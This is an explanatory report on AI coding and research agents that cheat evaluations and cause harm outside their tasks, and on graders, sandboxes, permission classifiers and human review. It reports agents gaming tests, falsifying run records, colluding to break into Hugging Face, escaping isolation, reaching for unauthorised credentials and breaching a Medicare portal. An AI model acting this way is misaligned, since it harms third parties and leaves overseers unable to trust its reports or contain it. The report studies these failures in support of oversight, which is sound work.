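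Some of these passes may come from misunderstandings. An agent that finds a test contradicting the description could take the test as its user's more recent instruction. In one transcript, Opus 4.1 justified returning the wrong value as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misread the task or invented an excuse. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier. But agents meet similar conflicts outside made-up tasks. OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, and following the description isn't enough to pass some of them.

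### How often agents take shortcuts on ordinary tasks

When a task is possible and the graders are well protected, successful cheating is much rarer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search its old logs for cheating, and had people confirm each successful case. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. They distinguish finding the answer somewhere the evaluator did not intend from gaming the grader.

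On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by looking up a later version of the code in 0.1 per cent of logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2 per cent. In one of these cases, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it switched off the check instead. The rate was 4.8 per cent on a benchmark in which agents must attack a server through one specific security flaw. Several models overloaded the server until it stopped responding, which the grader had no way to distinguish from the intended attack. All these rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. They also exclude failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common.

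The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on whether a shortcut is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents. The agents often recognised that the result was invalid and submitted it anyway. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

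If a model rarely cheats on one benchmark, that is only weak evidence that it will rarely cheat on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants four types of shortcut in 21 text games, a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even for shortcuts of the same type. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating attempts by every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suggests that training methods matter more.

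#### One model with three results

METR (2026) could not agree on a single measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends on how one scores the runs with detected cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
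|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

In some runs, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it adds that prompts and task wording can influence such rates.

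METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the affected runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Someone who saw only passes and failures would have arrived at the estimate in the last row, which is more than twenty times METR's usual measure. The programmer is in the same position if all she sees in the morning is that the goal has been achieved.

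### The Hugging Face incident

The shortcuts so far mostly spoiled a measurement, but in July 2026, agents looking for ways to fool a scorer broke into another company's systems. OpenAI gave two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, six days on its premises to study how the agents had behaved. The three published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

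On July 8, OpenAI began testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and by mistake gave many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

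Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string that counts as the solution to each task. They did not simply submit it, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They were wrong, but this belief led hundreds of agents to look for ways to deceive the scorer or alter their records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

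According to a press account by Small (2026), OpenAI's explanation is that the models were trying to cheat by searching for answers online. This is compatible with Wijk and colleagues' explanation, since both describe reward hacking, but the two suggest different precautions. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already generate them. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand complete transcripts to support their explanation, but they had little time and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

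The pursuit of a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. More than 90 per cent of the agents active during the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and that agents were generally inclined to help each other. Cooperation let them reach results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

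CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The behaviour that led to the intrusion had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The incident shows that harm from a faulty grading set-up can reach people who have nothing to do with the task. However, it happened during a test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, so it can't show how likely a coding agent is to attack anyone while repairing a login page.

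### What the countermeasures achieve

Zhong and colleagues tried several of the obvious remedies on their impossible tasks. The results below are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
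| Option to stop and ask for a person, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Instructions reduced hacking substantially on small problems but did little on realistic ones. Similarly, in *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Giving models the option to stop reduced hacking much more in OpenAI's models and slightly lowered their ordinary performance, but it had far less effect on Opus 4.1.

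Giving unattended agents a way to stop without succeeding deserves more attention than it usually gets. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often had impossible tasks, and so did a model that tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside server. A loop that accepts only success keeps such an agent working on a problem with no honest solution. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on normal bug fixes from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

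#### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the impossible tasks to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The programmer can get part of the benefit by showing the agent most of her tests and holding back a few that use other usernames and passwords. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests using such held-out tests to catch code with the expected answers written into it.

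The operator should run the held-out tests after the agent has finished. If the loop reports after every attempt whether it passed them, the agent can keep trying until one does, and the held-out tests become another target to optimise against.

#### Isolated graders

Making tests read-only prevents only some shortcuts. It helped most with Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the tests. Restoring the original tests before grading has a similar effect. CAISI found that several models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but none of those edits earned a pass because the scoring system discarded them.

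Isolation also has to cover the machines that run agents and graders. AISI reports that the attempt on its systems did no damage, which it credits to their secure design, though it has since strengthened them. Secure design may not always be enough, since OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated.

#### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show a shortcut that isn't visible in the finished code, but a long run produces too much text for a person to read. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review transcripts of runs that passed the impossible tasks. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on puzzles and 42 to 65 per cent on bug fixes.

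Suppose such a reviewer checks the 133 shortcuts from the login example. It never rejects correct work, and it overlooks the ordinary mistakes. The acceptance formula then gives:

| Shortcuts caught | One accepted step is correct | All twenty are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 2% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% |
| 87% | 95% | 37% |

Even the weaker reviewer makes a single job noticeably safer, but a long chain of steps remains unreliable. CAISI's reviewers were more accurate when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Evaluators can often give a reviewer the solution, but people who delegate a new task usually don't have one to give.

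Asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace reviewing its work, because models in AISI's tests did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The Hugging Face agents raise a further problem, because a transcript reviewer is also a grader that agents can optimise against. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

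#### Changes in training

Training can make the problem worse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models on the same benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases. R1-Zero, which is V3 with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers one family of models, and the survey calls it only suggestive. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit simple tasks went on to exploit harder ones. Some altered their own reward function and the training code, and tried to avoid detection.

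Models of similar ability differ greatly in how much they reward hack, which suggests that training could also reduce the behaviour. AISI considers training the more fundamental remedy but doubts that it will be easy, since developers have known about reward hacking for more than a year. The plans in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment testing.

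A lower rate of detected cheating after such changes could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to conceal its intentions. If a future model shows much less misconduct, METR will want evidence from inside the company that the model hasn't just become better at evading the monitors.

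## Harm that a check on the result does not see

An agent can do damage without trying to fool its grader. Suppose an agent repairs a login system overnight. In the morning, all the login tests pass, the login works, and the code contains no shortcut. But during the night, the agent copied part of the customer database to an outside service to get realistic accounts for testing, and this leaked the customers' details.

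When people call an agent trustworthy, they may mean that its work is correct or that it does no harm along the way. An agent can do correct work and still cause harm, and it can also fail without causing harm, for example if it doesn't repair the login but changes nothing else.

Whether a grader can detect harm depends on what it examines. A final-state grader examines what exists at the end of the run, such as the repaired code, while a whole-run grader examines the sequence of actions that led there. If two runs end in the same state, a final-state grader must give them the same verdict, even if one agent read a stranger's files along the way.

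IT Brief New Zealand reports an example from OpenAI's internal testing. A model had to improve a result on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and report it only on Slack. It improved the result by finding a better training schedule. But it then followed the contest's public instructions, got around the restrictions on outside access, and posted its work in the contest's public repository. A grader that measures only training speed would pass this run, even though comparing the model's actions with its original instructions would show the violation.

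A final-state grader that also checked the public repository would have caught the post. But that works only if someone thinks of the right place to look and the harm leaves a trace there, and reading a confidential file may leave none.

### Goals that leave something out

Harm of this kind doesn't require a faulty measurement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective measures some of the things a person cares about and omits others. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each a separate source of value to the person, and make four assumptions:

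- The person's utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A cost C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and ignores at least one.
- The agent keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can, and the omitted attributes can fall as far as this requires.

Their theorem shows that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes U below any given level if and only if, for each level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that, within the available resources, no gain in one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss in another.

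The following argument shows why the condition is sufficient. For any utility level u, however low, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, so some state in it has the highest proxy value. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute from that state leaves the proxy unchanged but frees resources, which the agent can use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its utility is below u.

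Suppose the login page and the payroll system share a server, and the two attributes are their waiting times, each with a minus sign. Giving the login page more capacity halves its waiting time but doubles payroll's, so the product of the two times never falls below 1. The company wants the total wait to be short, but the agent's goal includes only the login page's wait.

| Login wait (seconds) | Payroll wait (seconds) | Total wait (seconds) |
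|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent's first changes help the company, but later ones do increasing damage. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a proxy that made mistakes. Here the measurement of the login is already perfect, so better login tests would not help payroll.

An overnight agent doesn't optimise indefinitely, and much of what its goal leaves out doesn't compete with the goal for resources. A gate with a threshold can also stop the agent early. An agent whose goal is a one-second login wait can stop at the best row in the table, whereas one told to make login "as fast as possible" would continue to the last row and beyond.

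Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better if the objective can refer to the whole state of the world, but then someone has to list everything that matters. She can also do better if she can update the objective as the agent works, which requires someone to be there. The assumption about how far omitted attributes can fall suggests another remedy, which is to limit that fall. If the server reserves enough capacity to keep payroll's wait at two seconds or less, the total wait can't exceed 2.5 seconds once the login is faster than payroll, however hard the agent works on the login.

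### Incidents in 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline drawn from documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

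OpenAI said its models were looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". A grader that only compared the agent's answer with the correct spending figure would not have detected any of these actions.

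OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled by Australian inquiry*.

The review graded whole runs, billions of them from testing and training. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, which is a very low rate for billions of runs, although the search was still going on and may have missed cases. The review also found the harm only after it had happened.

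OpenAI now monitors test runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon credited this system when the company told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion. In November, the Australian government announced that it would make such reports compulsory.

In August, OpenAI described two other incidents at organisations that test its models. One was at the UK AI Security Institute, and Willison (2026) groups it with other accidental cyberattacks. The other was at Irregular, a security testing company whose exercises were supposed to have no internet connection. A set-up mistake gave them one, and the made-up target of an exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.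 Even a whole-run grader could have missed this, because the action matched the instructions and the error was that the target's name referred to a real website.

Days after the Australian breaches became public, OpenAI postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The incidents above, like the attack on Hugging Face, all occurred in developers' and testers' own runs, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

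### Limits that hold whatever the goal is

The reserved capacity in the server example protects payroll even if nobody mentions payroll in the goal. Several ordinary precautions also restrict what the agent can do instead of judging what it has achieved.

#### Limited permissions

An agent with limited permissions has only the access its task requires. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets coding agents work on computers shared by many scientists. Each agent runs in its user's own environment and submits jobs under the user's identity, so it has no more privileges than the user, and the operators can trace its actions to a person. The system can also prompt the user to approve actions that change something. The evidence for the system comes from case studies in which these mechanisms worked as designed.

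Such an agent can still do anything its user is allowed to do, including deleting her results. It may also find credentials that nobody meant it to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and started searching for other access tokens. Permissions also depend on the system that enforces them. The Medicare agent had no permission to read the internal files, but a flaw in the portal let it in.

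#### Isolation

Isolation disconnects the agent from everything outside its own environment, which is often called a sandbox. If the sandbox works, the agent can't leak data or attack a website, but it can still destroy the only copy of a file inside the sandbox.

Many tasks, such as researching medical spending online, also need an internet connection. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox may also fail because someone set it up wrongly, as at Irregular, or because the agents find a way out, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

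#### Reversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. Version control, which keeps old versions of code, makes most edits reversible, and an agent that works on a copy of a database can make mistakes without changing the original. But version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, so Claude Code's auto mode checks for such work before it allows commands that could discard it.

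Nobody can reverse a disclosure. OpenAI could ask for the NanoGPT post to be removed, but its readers would still know what was in it. Someone also has to notice damage before anyone can undo it, and in the Medicare case nobody noticed for almost two months.

#### Spending caps

A cap on money, time or the number of actions limits harm that builds up, such as the bill for rented computers or a flood of requests to someone else's website. It does little to prevent a single action that stays within the cap but has serious consequences. The NanoGPT model took about an hour to get past the restrictions, so a cap that allows a night's work would not have stopped it.

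### A grader for actions

These limits can't distinguish an old branch of the code that the programmer wants deleted from one that her colleague still needs. In an unattended run, a program has to judge the particular action. Claude Code's auto mode makes such judgements. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283.

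Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a dangerous action. It also found that the classifier performed worse when it received the explanations and tool output.

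The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reviews the actions it flagged again, this time writing out its reasoning. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if its mode doesn't allow that.

The classifier is also a grader, but it grades single actions instead of finished work. It makes the same two kinds of error, false rejections and false passes. In Anthropic's first published tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, and wrongly allowed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick verdict alone would have allowed only 6.6 per cent of those actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary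 calls. Anthropic accepted more false passes in exchange for fewer interruptions.

Later tests used other kinds of dangerous action. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

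| Dangerous actions | Cases | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | not given | 7% |
| Commands in the paid testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests | 128 scenarios | 81% |

Most of the range probably comes from differences between the cases, though the versions of auto mode also differ. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Ambiguous requests test this weakness directly. The independent test also found that many risky changes never reached the classifier, because the agent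 made them by editing project files.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. If the true rate is 17 per cent and the verdicts are independent, an agent that attempts four dangerous actions will get at least one through about 53 per cent of the time.

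The programmer can't find these misses in the morning by reading the list of blocked actions, because the list leaves out everything auto mode allowed. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode then blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and lets the other 17 go ahead. It also blocks about 400 harmless actions, so most of the list is false alarms.

An outsider can also cause harm by planting instructions on a web page to hijack the agent. The classifier never receives the page, so a separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

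Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The login repair doesn't require access to a live system, so before she goes home, the programmer can give the agent a separate copy of the code, a database of invented customers, and credentials that work nowhere else. She can also block network access, set a spending cap, and leave auto mode on for whatever the agent can still do.

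These protections apply only during the run, but the finished work may cause harm later. Suppose the new login function writes every password to a log file. The tests pass, and the classifier never reviews the edit because the edited file is inside the project. The harm starts when the first customer logs in after she puts the code into use.

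## How well people check agents' work, with and without AI help

Someone who reviews an agent's login function before release might notice that it writes every password to a log file. This is why the usual advice is to keep a person in the loop. That advice assumes people are better graders than the tests and models they back up.

Some people clearly can check agents' work well. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the Lean expert found poor definitions in a proof that the proof assistant had accepted. But these reviewers knew their field, had been asked to look for faults, and had time to do so. The Lean review alone took a week. Their results may not apply to someone who approves an agent's changes between two meetings.

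### People who watch machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

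| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists saw the same kind of image whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and they could have ignored the suggestion. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

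Programmers who approve an agent's actions one at a time seem to do no better. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor checking. The planted commands are better evidence. Paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of them, a false-pass rate of about 86 per cent. If people approve 93 per cent of safe actions and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, their approval multiplies the odds that an action is safe by only about 1.1. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different groups of people.

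In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as spotting when the algorithm is wrong, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. He proposed requiring institutions to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

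Imperfect review may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong work that passes the tests, and rejects no correct work, does as much good as halving the tests' false-pass rate. However, this assumes that she stays just as attentive once she knows the tests have passed, and automation bias would be expected to make her less so. Green's point still holds, because requiring a reviewer doesn't determine how many faults the reviewer will find.

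### Review under a growing load

The most detailed record of how agents affect human review comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.) The firm reached the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

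The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The next table converts these shares into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
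|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more in total than before, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19 per cent of pull requests to 84 per cent.

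Over the period, the number of changes the typical reviewer approved without comment doubled, while the number she reviewed with comments stayed at about three a month. We would expect this if she had no more time for reviewing, though she may still have read the changes she approved without comment carefully.

He and colleagues detected no damage from the thinner review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little. But these measures miss undiscovered bugs, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. They also expect most firms to see smaller gains in output, because the one they studied had many new projects and did not limit what its developers spent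 on AI tools.

#### Which changes people review

When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month at this firm, they found that people were about as likely to review AI-authored changes as others. The AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. For contributors the study classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was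 already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the agents they run were in use, so these people worked with less review than others even then.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. Teams should scrutinize these contributors' changes more than core members' changes, because these contributors know less about what a change might break.

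When people do review AI-written code, it takes at least as much work as reviewing other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds at their firm, but people left about 9 per cent more comments on AI-generated code.

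#### A person in the conversation

These studies concern review after the agent has finished. A programmer who talks to the agent throughout the day might notice unchecked work sooner. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, split 45 real sessions with a coding agent into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. They estimate that 23.4 per cent of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95 per cent interval 17 to 36 per cent).

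Even compiling the code, running the changed program or opening the page in a browser counted as a check. Only 4.5 per cent of the checks found were formal tests. The agents also kept to-do lists, and for 186 of the 322 items they marked complete after editing, the log contains no check between the edit and the mark.

All 45 sessions come from the first author's computer, and he also audited the program that recognised the checks. Its first version put the unchecked share at 42 per cent because it missed several ways the agent tested its own work. The logs also don't record what the person checked by hand afterwards. They do show that someone who receives a finished answer in an ordinary conversation can't assume it has been tested.

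Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This may well be better supervision, since approving each step achieved so little in the test with planted commands. However, the study can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and nobody is there to interrupt during an overnight run.

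### How often people still have to step in

Supervision would matter less if agents rarely needed help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate at which agents succeeded on their own depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. A person was needed for most tasks of four hours or more, and for more than half of the shorter ones.

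Part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warns that its researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, or at least have chosen differently. The measurement also depends on a grader. In an earlier report in the series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. That report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

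When agents succeed 46 per cent of the time, a researcher still has to check every result, because she doesn't know which ones are good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

In October, agents did an average of 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on checking would have about ten minutes for each of those hours.

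### The economics of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around this imbalance. In the paper's model, the cost of having a machine do measurable work falls quickly, but the cost of verifying that work falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap between the two costs widens, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

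The model also explains why a sensible firm might knowingly release unchecked work. A review is worth its cost to the firm if

(share of work that is wrong) × (chance that the reviewer catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the review.

Suppose 4 per cent of the login repairs that pass the tests are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those. A broken login costs the firm $2,000, so a review saves it $40 on average. If the reviewer's hour costs $100, the firm does better by skipping the review. But if a broken login also costs the customers $10,000, the review saves the firm and its customers $240 on average, and skipping it is a mistake. The firm has no reason to count the customers' losses unless someone makes it pay for them.

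People who can check agents' work may also become harder to hire. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by first doing it as juniors, and that agents are taking over the junior work. The shortage is a prediction from a model, and the events at the firm in He and colleagues' study are too recent to test it. Those events do fit the model's starting point well, since the firm's output grew twice as fast as its pool of reviewers.

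If a team can't review every change and picks one in five at random, and its reviewers catch half the faults they see, it stops one fault in ten. Random review is mainly useful for estimating how common faults are. To prevent harm, the team has to give most of its attention to changes where a mistake would do the most harm, such as code that handles passwords or payments. After studying one firm, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The firm they studied measured success by counting merged pull requests, and that count didn't show any of the shift from human to automated review.

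### Critique and debate, step by step

AI could also help people check more work in the same amount of time. Researchers study this as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Its methods rely on the same asymmetry as Wei's verifier's law: it's often easier to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out than to find it.

Take the earlier login lock, which counts the ten wrong guesses separately for each browser session. With a model as critic, the review goes like this:

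1. The agent submits the change.
2. A second model searches it for faults. It reports that anyone who opens a new browser session gets ten more guesses.
3. The programmer tests this claim by opening two sessions and guessing wrongly eleven times.
4. If the claim is true, she rejects the change. If it's false, she moves on to the next claim.

She might have had to read the whole module to find the fault herself, but she can test the critic's claim in a few minutes without having to trust the critic.

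A critic might invent faults or leave out real ones, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models defend opposite answers to a question, such as whether the login is safe to release. They take turns arguing and rebutting over several rounds, and each can read the other's arguments. A judge who knows less than either model reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the model with the true answer usually wins. The debaters can also narrow a large disagreement to one small point the judge can settle, such as what happens on the eleventh guess.

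#### Tests with human judges

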